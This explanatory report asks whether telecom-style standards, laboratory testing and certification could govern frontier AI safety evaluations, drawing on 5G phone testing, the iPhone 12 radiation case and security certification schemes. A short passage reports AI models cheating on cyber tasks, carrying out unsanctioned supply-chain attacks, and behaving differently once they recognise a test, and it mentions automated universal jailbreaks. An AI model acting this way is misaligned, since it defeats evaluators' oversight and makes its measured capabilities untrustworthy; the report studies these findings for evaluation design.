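# Can Telecom-Style Standards and Certification Bodies Govern Frontier AI Safety Evaluations?

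## What are standards, conformity assessment and frontier safety evaluations?

Technical standards are published documents that set out what a product, service or organisation should be like, or how to measure it. Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection, audit or certification, that a product or organisation meets such requirements. Telecommunications has a well-developed system for both. Before a mobile phone goes on sale, standards organisations have written the specifications, laboratories have tested samples against them and certification bodies have issued certificates. In many countries a regulator has also given type approval, which is legal authorisation to sell that model based on the sample tests.

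Frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, have no such system. Developers and governments test whether they can, for example, break into computer networks or help with biological weapons, but the tests follow no common specification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges in its account of outside assessments that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and that few organisations can do the work. Borrowing the telecom system is an obvious remedy. Whether it could govern frontier evaluations depends on what its parts do and what a frontier evaluation is.

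### Standards, and why firms follow them

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, quotes Guide 2 as defining a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A test suite that one company or government institute writes for itself doesn't meet this definition, even if it is excellent and others copy it, because it has gone through no consensus procedure. A body that has such a procedure is a standards development organisation (SDO). SDOs include ISO, IEC, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the European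 telecom body ETSI and Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA).

Standards are generally voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European SDOs, describes the European Union's formal process for doing this. Once the EU's official journal lists a document as a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding EU rules.

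A standard can specify either how a product must perform or how it must be built. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample, and the manufacturer may use any material that passes. A design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel even if it would withstand the pressure. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave room for invention. A conformance test is the published procedure, with limits, used to determine whether a product follows its specification.

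For AI, the more important distinction between standards is why firms adopt them. Interoperability standards, such as a common railway gauge, let products work together. Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that industry develops these standards with little prompting, because compatible products can reach a larger market. Firms have less reason to adopt standards that limit harm to others, such as pollution, because they pay for the safeguards while outsiders receive much of the benefit. Pressure to comply therefore usually has to come from legislators, customers or public opinion. Phones are subject to both kinds of standard. Manufacturers would want their phones to connect to every network even without regulation, while limits on radio interference protect other people.

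Almost all safety standards for frontier models are meant to limit harm rather than to make products work together. Roberts and Ziosi note that, open models aside, different companies' AI systems have little need to work together. A chatbot still works if a rival firm uses a different method to test for knowledge of pathogens. The 50 standards experts they interviewed described low adoption of international AI standards in general, with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, as a partial exception. Some said that companies such as OpenAI were largely absent from the standards committees. The interviews centred on fairness in language models, so they are only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities, but the reasoning about incentives does not depend on fairness. Customers cannot be relied on to enforce standards either. In some industries a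 dominant buyer can demand certificates from all its suppliers, but the buyers of general-purpose models are scattered across every sector, and few have that much bargaining power.

### The layers of conformity assessment

Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to show what conformity assessment can miss. Buyers may want assurance that the pot is electrically safe, but if the standard covers only the cord and not the heating element, even careful laboratory testing to that standard can't provide that assurance. The choice of requirement comes before any measurement and limits what the measurement can show.

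Once there is a suitable standard, a laboratory tests a sample. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The laboratory reports the results, and someone must then review them and make a decision, which ISO/IEC defines as the conclusion that the object has or has not been shown to fulfil the requirements. Only after that can a statement be issued that the pot conforms. The statement is a certification if an independent body issues it and a declaration if the manufacturer does. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee.

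The same test on the same pot can be first-, second- or third-party work, depending on who performs or controls it. A manufacturer that tests the pot in its own laboratory does first-party assessment. A department store that tests a few samples before it orders ten thousand does second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the product. A laboratory that is independent of the manufacturer and has no such interest does third-party assessment. A consultant who acts for the manufacturer and under its direction is still doing first-party work, because the manufacturer controls the test. ISO/IEC counts regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf among the organisations that represent users, so a government test is probably second-party. Writers on AI tend to call any outside test "third-party", which hides the difference between second- and third-party work.

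Regulators decide how independent an assessor must be by judging the risk. Carnahan and Phelps write that a manufacturer's own declaration is generally enough where a faulty product would do little damage, where penalties deter cheating, or where the authorities can pull bad products off the market. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires children's products to be tested by independent laboratories, and it backs those tests with fines, import checks and recalls.

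ISO and IEC publish a norm for the body that works at each layer:

| Layer | What the body examines | What it issues | Norm for the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Samples of a product | A test report | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certification | Evidence that the product meets its requirements, often including test reports | A certificate for the product | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification | How an organisation runs its processes | A certificate for the organisation | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
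| Accreditation | The competence and impartiality of a laboratory, inspection body or certification body | Formal recognition for a stated scope of work | ISO/IEC 17011 |

These norms set requirements for the organisations that check products, not for the products themselves. They cover, for example, whether a laboratory can produce valid results and whether a certification body is free of commercial pressure from its clients. Laboratories, inspection bodies and certification bodies are collectively called conformity assessment bodies. ISO itself does not certify anyone, according to its *Conformity assessment* web page. The norms change infrequently. The edition of ISO/IEC 17065 that Carnahan and Phelps cite dates from 2012, and *Conformity assessment* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, opened the final draft of a revision for comment only in August 2026.

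Management-system certificates are easy to mistake for product certificates. A factory certified to ISO 9001, the common standard for quality management, has shown an auditor that it has documented procedures and follows them, but the auditor did not test its products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is of the same type, so it is no evidence about what any particular model can do.

Accreditation is a check on the laboratories and certifiers that assess products, but accreditation bodies need checking too. According to Carnahan and Phelps, each accreditation body declares its own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditation bodies from elsewhere evaluate it as peers. On that basis, they can sign mutual recognition agreements, under which one country or scheme accepts another's test results or certificates. A manufacturer can then export a product without paying for the same test twice. Two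 world associations, one for laboratory accreditation and one for the accreditation of certifiers, used to run separate recognition arrangements. The Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) took over the work of both on 1 January 2026, with a single arrangement.

### What a frontier safety evaluation is

Tests of frontier models examine what a model can do, whether the safeguards around it work, and how it behaves when it hasn't been prompted to misbehave.

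A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, when testers try to bring out its abilities. This effort, called elicitation, covers prompting, software tools, extra training and the amount of computation the model may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack from start to finish. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed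 it in 3 of 10.

In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to defeat a model's protections: its trained refusals, the filters on its input and output, or the removal of dangerous material from its training data. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many forbidden requests) against the best-defended systems. In October, it published an assessment of data filtering in openly released protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but would not necessarily survive further training by whoever downloads the model.

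A behavioural evaluation looks at what a model tends to do on its own. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Behaviour also affects the other kinds of test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a study in which all five models tested took shortcuts or forbidden actions to find the hidden strings that count as a solution. A model that finds the string by cheating has not shown the skill that the task was meant to measure. Some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), whereas a simple product such as a coffee pot cannot detect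 that it is being tested.

Companies do much of this testing themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an internal team typically first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors may rerun the company's tests, apply their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. The Forum calls all three third-party assessment, but under ISO/IEC's definition, an outsider who provides expertise under the developer's control is doing first-party work. The Forum says it has not yet mapped its categories onto the formal vocabulary.

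Governments also test AI systems, through AI safety institutes. The UK's institute, AISI, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3. Korea has its own institute, also called AISI. An international network of such institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation practices. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete unaided.

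AISI uses a similar measure, the time horizon, for cybersecurity. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, runs the models on all the tasks, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. This estimate is conditional on tasks similar to those in the suite, AISI's own testing set-up, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task.

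Each of those conditions affects the result. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and the upper end of the scale is based on six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI keeps the token budget low so that results are comparable across models, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. In the simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks more would probably still help. With no token limit, the newest models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Other results are comparisons. For example, AISI found that the best openly released model trailed the leading closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months.

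### Three jobs: writing, running and deciding

Governing an evaluation can mean writing the test, running it, or deciding what follows from the result. For the coffee pot, different institutions do these jobs. An SDO writes the standard and a laboratory runs the test. A certification body then grants or refuses the certificate, while a regulator, which may have had no part in the testing, can fine the manufacturer or order a recall. ISO/IEC's "decision" covers only whether the pot meets its requirements, so keeping a failing pot off the shelves takes legal authority or a retailer that refuses to stock it.

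Frontier testing divides the jobs differently. AISI writes and runs its own cyber tasks without an SDO. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A proposal to bring in standards and certification bodies could change any one of these jobs without changing the others. An SDO might set rules for how testers report token budgets and failed attempts without deciding which models are too dangerous to release. An accredited laboratory might run tests that AISI wrote. A legislature might forbid the release of a model above some threshold and let specialists choose the test.

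The jobs call for different strengths. Writing a good test takes knowledge of how attackers work and, if the test is to be a standard, the patience to reach consensus. Running one takes access to the model, skill in elicitation and a secure place to do it. Deciding whether a model passes takes a mandate and a limit to compare the result with, and many frontier results have no such limit. No certification body could pass or fail Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its 16-minute result until somebody with the authority to do so had set a limit on the number of minutes.

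## How does a mobile phone get tested and certified?

A new 5G phone has to satisfy both mobile operators and regulators before it goes on sale. Operators want evidence that it will work on their networks without disturbing other users, and regulators want evidence that it complies with the law on radio interference and on how much radio energy the user's body absorbs. Both rely on laboratory tests of a few sample phones. Most of the operators' tests come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which standards development organizations from several regions, including ETSI and Korea's TTA, jointly write the specifications for mobile networks.

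### The specification and its matching test

At 3GPP, different groups of engineers write the requirements and the tests. 3GPP's register entry for *NR; User Equipment (UE) radio transmission and reception* (2017), the document that sets how a 5G phone's radio must perform, lists the working group RAN4 as responsible. The entry for the matching conformance tests, 3GPP's *NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification* (2017), lists another group, RAN5. For each requirement, RAN5 works out how a laboratory should set up the phone, what it should measure and which readings count as a pass.

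The tests arrive later than the requirements. RAN4's specification came under change control in January 2018, meaning that 3GPP had approved a version and would alter it only through formal requests. RAN5's test specification reached the same stage in September 2018. The Global Certification Forum (GCF), an industry scheme, had announced that it would use RAN5's test cases. It has certified 5G devices since April 2019, about fifteen months after the requirements came under change control, according to NGMN's *Global Certification Forum*, a profile from an alliance of mobile operators. A participant says in RCR Wireless' *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem* that GCF could go only as fast as 3GPP did.

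RAN5 kept revising the tests after approval. The change history in ETSI's *5G; NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification* (2024) lists more than 80 changes from December 2018, three months after the document came under change control. The February 2025 edition (ETSI, 2025) runs to 2,095 pages and covers only radio tests in 5G's lower frequency range. Five companion documents deal with the higher range, performance and other matters.

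### One test in numbers

A phone that transmits too strongly can interfere with other channels and systems, while one that transmits too weakly can connect in a smaller area. 3GPP's *6.2B.1 UE Maximum Output Power for DC* gives these reasons for testing maximum output power.

For an ordinary phone in band n78, a widely used 5G band around 3.5 GHz, 3GPP's *Transmitter characteristics* sets the nominal maximum transmit power at 23 dBm, or about 200 milliwatts. The phone's actual maximum may be up to 2 dB higher or 3 dB lower, which allows a range of roughly 100 to 316 milliwatts. To check this, a laboratory connects the phone's antenna connector to an instrument that imitates a base station, instructs the phone to transmit at full power and measures its output power over at least one millisecond.

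No instrument measures power exactly, so 3GPP caps the error of a laboratory's test system. 3GPP's *FR1 MUs up to 7.125GHz* (2025), a request to amend the test specification, gives the cap for this band as ±1.0 dB on channels up to 40 MHz wide and ±1.6 dB on wider ones. 3GPP also relaxes both power limits during the test by a "test tolerance", which is 1.0 dB here.

| | Lowest power | Highest power |
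|---|---|---|
| What the specification allows | 20 dBm (100 mW) | 25 dBm (316 mW) |
| What the laboratory may read for a pass | 19 dBm (79 mW) | 26 dBm (398 mW) |

The relaxation favours the manufacturer. On a 40 MHz channel it equals the largest permitted error, so a phone that meets the specification won't fail because of the instruments. However, a phone whose true output is 27 dBm, or 501 milliwatts, could give a reading of 26 dBm and pass. On a 100 MHz channel the permitted error is larger than the relaxation, so a phone can wrongly fail as well as wrongly pass. A phone with a true output of exactly 25 dBm might give a reading of 26.6 dBm and fail, while one at 27.6 dBm might pass. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the phone is within the specification, but anyone who knows the published figures can work out how far outside it a passing phone could be.

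Companies that make test equipment negotiate those error figures. One of them, Keysight, proposed the 2025 amendment to update the figures for frequencies up to 7.125 GHz. Some existing figures above 6 GHz were based on a single equipment maker's analysis, and 3GPP treated them as working assumptions until others had supplied theirs. Rohde & Schwarz, a competitor, asked for more time to evaluate some of the new figures, so Keysight put those in square brackets.

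### Laboratories and industry certification

The manufacturer next needs a laboratory and a certification scheme. The PTCRB scheme, which operators created, mainly covers North American frequency bands, and the GCF scheme mainly covers those used elsewhere, according to *PTCRB and GCF testing*, a page by the testing company Bureau Veritas.

Under PTCRB's procedure, the manufacturer files a request and chooses a primary laboratory. The laboratory determines which tests apply based on the phone's features, runs them and submits the documentation. The manufacturer adds its own documents and pays a fee to CTIA, the US wireless industry association, which administers the scheme. CTIA checks that the phone has met all the requirements and then issues the certification notice.

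A manufacturer that can choose its laboratory might look for a lenient one. PTCRB requires laboratories to be independent of manufacturers and to show this through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. Under PTCRB's *Program Management Document* (2025), the laboratory also uploads the test results to a database that CTIA's staff and the operators on the scheme's steering group can consult.

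The list of required tests changes four times a year. A phone must pass all the applicable tests in one of the two most recent versions of the list on the day it completes certification, so a manufacturer that takes too long has to meet newer requirements. A new test spends at least 90 days in a provisional category. Before it can become a full requirement, PTCRB's working group must approve it, at least one fully qualified laboratory must offer it, and a validated version must have been on the market for at least 30 days. These conditions prevent PTCRB from requiring a test that no laboratory can yet run.

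Manufacturers, laboratories and equipment makers sit alongside operators in the working group. If the group can't reach consensus, the operators' steering group decides, by simple majority if it comes to a vote. The same operators vote on waiver requests. The companies that would have to deal with a bad phone on their networks therefore have the final say on the requirements.

GCF uses three kinds of test. Conformance tests check the phone against the standards, interoperability tests check that it works with other devices and with networks, and field trials test it on live commercial networks with equipment from different suppliers. These tests cover radio behaviour and compatibility, while separate schemes cover the security of network equipment.

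Mainwaring, a consultant to the ITU, described GCF's procedure in seminar slides from 2012. Accredited laboratories did the testing, but the manufacturer assessed its own phone against the criteria and declared, with supporting evidence, that it met them. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary this is a first-party declaration, though the industry calls it certification. GCF has a formal process, called a "contest", for challenging a device's certification.

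Operators still decide which phones to accept. According to PTCRB, a certificate may speed up an operator's own approval and will "most likely assure" access to the network.

### Three routes to legal approval

In the United States, the legal right to sell a phone comes from a certification under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), not from industry certification. The FCC can delegate the work to a Telecommunication Certification Body, a private certifier that it recognises. The certifier reviews the applicant's test data and issues the certification under the FCC's authority, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015). The certification covers every unit identical to the tested sample. The US also has a lighter procedure, the supplier's declaration of conformity, for products such as many computer peripherals, but a phone's transmitters don't qualify. Under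 this procedure, the supplier tests the product, keeps the records and declares that it complies, without applying to the FCC.

The European Union relies much more on the manufacturer. Under its Radio Equipment Directive, no authority approves a phone before it goes on sale. The manufacturer assesses the phone, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A phone that meets harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover, a rule that a Commission decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, restates for radio equipment. The manufacturer needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, only in some cases, mainly when it has not followed harmonised standards on the use of radio spectrum, though many manufacturers consult one anyway.

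In Korea, the government makes the certification decision. Under the Radio Waves Act, a designated laboratory tests the phone, the National Radio Research Agency certifies it, and the manufacturer can then apply the KC mark. Less risky equipment needs only registration. If no existing technical standard fits a product, the Act allows the agency to assess it against other domestic or international standards and grant an interim certification, with conditions on where and for how long the manufacturer may sell it.

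| | United States | European Union | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who clears a phone for sale | A certification body that the FCC recognises | The manufacturer | The National Radio Research Agency |
| Who tests it | A laboratory that the FCC recognises | A laboratory of the manufacturer's choice | A laboratory that the agency designates or recognises |
| What the buyer sees | FCC identification number | CE mark | KC mark |

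Only the American and Korean routes amount to type approval. In the EU, manufacturers don't have to wait for a certificate, but the system depends more heavily on the authorities that check products after they go on sale.

Mutual recognition reduces the work of completing several of these procedures. GCF and PTCRB accept each other's test data, as Bureau Veritas notes, so one set of laboratory results can serve both schemes. Governments have similar agreements. Under a telecom arrangement within APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, regulators can accept test reports from one another's laboratories and, at a later stage, one another's certifications. The US and the EU have a separate agreement that includes telecom equipment.

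Under these agreements, countries accept each other's laboratories and certifiers as competent but keep their own limits. The US and Korea, for instance, cap the energy that a user's head may absorb at 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue. The EU's cap is 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams. One laboratory can test a phone for all three markets, but it must check the phone against both limits.

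### When a certified phone changes

Manufacturers alter phones after certification, mostly through software updates. The FCC's rules sort these changes by their effect on radio emissions. A software change that doesn't affect emissions, such as a camera app update, requires no filing, and even someone other than the certificate holder may make it, according to the eCFR's *§ 2.1043 Changes in certificated equipment*.

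For changes that do involve the radio, the rule provides three classes of "permissive change", which don't need a new certification:

- Class I covers modifications that leave the phone performing at least as well as the manufacturer originally reported. The manufacturer files nothing.
- Class II covers modifications that worsen the reported performance but keep it within the legal limits. The manufacturer must submit new test results for the affected characteristics and can't sell the modified phone until it receives an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable.
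- Class III covers new software that takes a transmitter outside its approved frequency range, type of modulation or maximum power, or that changes the circumstances in which it transmits. The manufacturer must show by testing that the equipment still complies, including with the limits on human exposure, and must wait for the acknowledgement before it loads the software.

Class III applies only to software-defined radios, whose emissions can change without a hardware change, and only if the equipment has had no Class II change. Other changes to the maximum power rating or to the circuits that determine frequency require a new certification.

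Before the FCC created Class III in 2001, a manufacturer that wanted to change an approved transmitter's frequency, power or type of emission had to apply for a new approval and wait for it, as the Federal Register's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) recounts. That made little sense for radios that new software could reconfigure, so the Class III procedure was shorter, but it still required tests and an acknowledgement before release.

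The system is workable because engineers can usually tell in advance whether a change to a phone will affect its radio emissions, and can then retest only the affected characteristics. A developer that gives a frontier model further training has no equally reliable way to tell which of the model's abilities have stayed the same.

### How France caught the iPhone 12

Tests before sale can miss faults, and manufacturers sometimes apply them in ways that regulators dispute. Market surveillance authorities therefore test phones already in the shops. France's radio agency, ANFR, had an accredited laboratory check 141 phones, including Apple's iPhone 12, according to ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12*. The tests measured the specific absorption rate (SAR), the rate at which the body absorbs radio energy, in watts per kilogram of tissue. The limit for the limbs, including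 the hand that holds the phone, is 4 W/kg.

The iPhone 12 had been on sale in the EU since October 2020. Apple had tested it with a notified body and found it within the limit. In July 2022, ANFR's laboratory measured 5.615 W/kg, about 40% over the limit. The Commission's eventual decision records the dispute that followed. Its reasoning appears in English in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law.

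Apple contested how the laboratory had set up the phone, not the limit itself. Apple's *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* explains that an iPhone has sensors that distinguish a hand or pocket from a static surface such as a table, and that it transmits at slightly higher power on the table. The laboratory had clamped the phone tightly against a phantom, a stand-in for the human body. Apple argued that the clamped phone could not detect any movement, so it did not reduce its power, which it would have done in a real hand.

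The harmonised standard's measurement method did not cover phones with such functions, so Apple and ANFR had to negotiate a new procedure. Apple first proposed leaving a 1 mm gap between the phone and the phantom and attaching a motor to make the phone vibrate. ANFR refused, arguing that exposure was likely to be highest at direct contact and that the motor, an artificial device, might not reflect real use. The Commission later agreed with ANFR and added that proprietary test tools are unsuitable for an independent evaluation, especially when the manufacturer won't disclose the algorithm that controls them.

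The two sides then settled on another of Apple's proposals. The phone would touch the phantom, and someone would press its volume button every 20 seconds to trigger the sensor. In August 2023, the accredited laboratory CETECOM measured 5.74 W/kg using this procedure, slightly more than in the first test. Apple objected again, saying that the phone's position had prevented the tester from pressing the button and that CETECOM had wrongly added 4G and 5G exposure together. The Commission found no firm evidence for the button complaint, and CETECOM confirmed that the phone exceeded the limit on 4G alone.

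ANFR ordered the phone off the French market on 12 September 2023. Apple, which according to ANFR had repeatedly refused to offer a software fix, then issued one that kept the phone permanently in its lower-power state. New measurements showed that the fix worked, and ANFR lifted the ban on 15 December, as ANFR's *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France* (2023) reports. But Apple activated the fix only on networks in France and maintained that the phone had been compliant all along. Ireland's regulator agreed with Apple and formally objected to the French measure, relying on Apple's documents and test reports rather than testing a phone itself.

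That objection obliged the Commission to decide the matter for the whole EU. In August 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025) declared the French withdrawal justified. Apple said it still disagreed with ANFR's testing approach but would extend the update across the EU, according to The Star's *Apple to lower iPhone 12 radio power across EU* (2025). By then Apple had stopped placing the model on the EU market.

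Surveillance found a fault that the manufacturer's own assessment had missed, and it led to a remedy. But just over three years passed between the first failed measurement and the promise of an EU-wide fix, even though the physical quantity was agreed, the limit was undisputed and the result was well above it. The delay came from the question of what counts as a fair test of a product that adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings. The same question is harder to answer for frontier models that can recognise an evaluation.

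### Why firms comply

Much of the compliance in telecom takes no enforcement, because nobody will buy a phone that can't connect.

Operators add commercial pressure. GCF and PTCRB certification is legally voluntary, but PTCRB's full operator members require it for every device. One reason is that other operators' customers roam onto their networks with phones the host operator has never examined, and a common certificate gives some assurance that those phones will do no harm. Another is that small operators often can't afford their own laboratory. PTCRB can also put manufacturers on probation for violations.

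Manufacturers also benefit, because without a common scheme they would need a separate round of tests for each operator. GCF uses this as a selling point in a brochure, with a chart of a manufacturer's cumulative testing costs across several operators, with and without the scheme.

Regulators have the strongest sanction, since they can bar a phone from sale. They need it most for requirements like the SAR limit, because a phone that exceeds the limit works normally on the network and its owner won't notice anything wrong. Compatibility and the operators' interest in a healthy network therefore give the manufacturer little reason to correct it. Apple limited its fix to the one country that had banned the phone, and extended it only after the Commission had ruled.

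## How well has certification worked for security?

Phone tests measure fixed quantities, such as power in milliwatts, but a security tester has to anticipate an adversary who will look for whatever the test left out. A product can meet every requirement in its specification and still fall to an attack that its writers never considered. People who test a frontier model's safeguards face the same difficulty, so security certification is the closest precedent for certifying frontier models. It also has a long track record, because governments have certified products under the main international scheme since about 2000.

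### How the schemes work

Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that applies to almost any product with security functions, from smartcards to operating systems. The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the part of the product under evaluation and lists the security requirements it is supposed to meet. Vendors usually take these requirements from a protection profile, a template for one class of product. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor then submits the security target and supporting evidence to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the security target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. If the product passes, a national authority issues the certificate and a public report. Under an international arrangement, member countries recognise one another's certificates.

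Some of the requirements are functional, such as encrypting stored data. Others are assurance requirements, which set how much evidence the laboratory must see that the functions work. Common Criteria groups these into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that a laboratory has examined the product's security functions more closely, not necessarily that the product has more of them. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), whose *sec-certs* project at Masaryk University analyses certification records, note that the scheme focuses mainly on the development process, assuming that a sound process will usually produce a secure product. An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

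FIPS 140 is a narrower American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that carry out encryption. US federal agencies must buy products with validated modules. NIST runs the validation programme jointly with Canada. According to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* by Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, 23 accredited laboratories worldwide do the testing. A laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, who return comments until they are satisfied and then issue a certificate, generally valid for five years. Lawlor warns vendors that the module must conform completely.

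The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) covers mobile network equipment. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, leads it jointly with 3GPP. According to atsec's *Telecommunication Industry*, a page by another testing laboratory, auditors examine how the vendor develops and maintains its products, and a laboratory tests the products against 3GPP's security assurance specifications. The laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and, under GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) Security Test Laboratory Competency Guidelines*, must show that it is competent to test against those specifications. Unlike an ISO 9001 certificate, NESAS covers both the organisation and the product.

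3GPP writes the NESAS tests much as it writes its radio tests. Its *Catalogue of security requirements and related test cases for virtualized network product*, for instance, requires the product to be correctly installed, running and connected over all its standard interfaces before testing starts. In a GSMA presentation, Leadbeater lists benefits of NESAS, including a common set of requirements for operators to use in procurement and less duplicate testing for vendors. Those are good reasons to have a common scheme, but they don't show that NESAS-tested equipment resists attack better.

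### Slow certificates and fast patches

FIPS 140 shows that a certification scheme can develop a backlog even when it has enough laboratories. In October 2025, Lawlor estimated that a simple module needed two to four months of testing, after which the laboratory's report spent 13 to 15 months in the government's queue. By his count, about 15 people ran the programme, and 236 modules were in the review process.

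The delays date back to at least 2013, when Minnoch (2013), who worked at another laboratory, estimated that reports waited 5.5 months for the reviewers' first comments. By 2020, the backlog was nearly two years. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* says that in February 2024, when only 19 modules had completed validation under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, the programme announced that vendors already in the queue could get an interim certificate, valid for two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) says these certificates give less assurance because the reviewers examined the modules less rigorously. atsec thought the queue had become much shorter by late 2024, but a year later Lawlor thought the measure had not significantly reduced waiting times.

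The queue has shortened since. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days, but the backlog was down to about six months. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said his office had achieved this despite losing staff and ultimately wanted to validate modules in "days". On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 entries, about a quarter fewer than Lawlor had counted 14 months earlier. Only a dozen of the modules shown were still waiting for a review to begin, and all those under review had reached that stage less than four months earlier. Reviewers and laboratories were still exchanging comments on many others. Another 226 modules were still at the laboratories, according to NIST's *IUT List*.

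Even a year's wait is long for software. The programming language Go has a built-in cryptographic module, maintained by the company Geomys. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a daily history of the module's progress, shows version 1.0.0 in the queue by 20 May 2025. It waited 200 days for its review to start. NIST issued the certificate on 27 April 2026, 342 days after the module first appeared in that history. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) explains that Go had by then released a newer version of the module, with safety improvements and an algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. The newer version had joined the queue only days before version 1.0.0 was certified, and it was still there in early November.

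A certificate applies to the version the laboratory tested. If the vendor later fixes a flaw, customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, acknowledges in its policy that a provider sometimes can't use validated modules and also keep its software free of known vulnerabilities. In those cases it generally prefers the repaired version, because known vulnerabilities can create risks that outweigh the value of validation.

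After FedRAMP approved that policy, Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes a validated module, began offering customers patched versions, as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps the allowance but excludes new algorithms that come with an update. The arrangement resembles the FCC's permissive changes for phones.

Certificates can also lapse while the product stays the same. On 21 September 2026, NIST moved all remaining validations under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a "historical" list. Some cloud providers were still waiting for the replacement module to be certified. FedRAMP (2026) told them they could keep the old module or switch early to the new one, but should record either choice as an open vulnerability. The US Election Assistance Commission requires cryptography in voting systems to have an active validation when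 it certifies the system (EAC, 2026), so the deadline meant it had to make arrangements to keep certification from stalling.

Under Common Criteria, a vendor can get small changes to a certified product approved through a maintenance update, without a full re-evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Another dealt with a vulnerable feature by changing the guidance so that customers would leave it off. In several, the flaw was argued to be outside the evaluated part of the product, but the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

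### Vulnerabilities in certified products

The *sec-certs* team matched 5,356 current and archived Common Criteria certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database. For 362 of them, or about 7%, the team found at least one known vulnerability in the certified product.

That share is almost certainly too low. The team could match only 684 certificates to any product record in the database, and 53% of those had a vulnerability. But 53% is probably too high, because many products get a record only when somebody reports a flaw in them. The team found only two distinct vulnerabilities across all certified smartcards, apparently because that industry mostly reports its flaws elsewhere. The team left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis.

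About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some vendors may have patched the certified version, but it is often unclear from the public documents whether they did. The most common flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, followed by failures to check input properly. An earlier study of open-source software found much the same mix.

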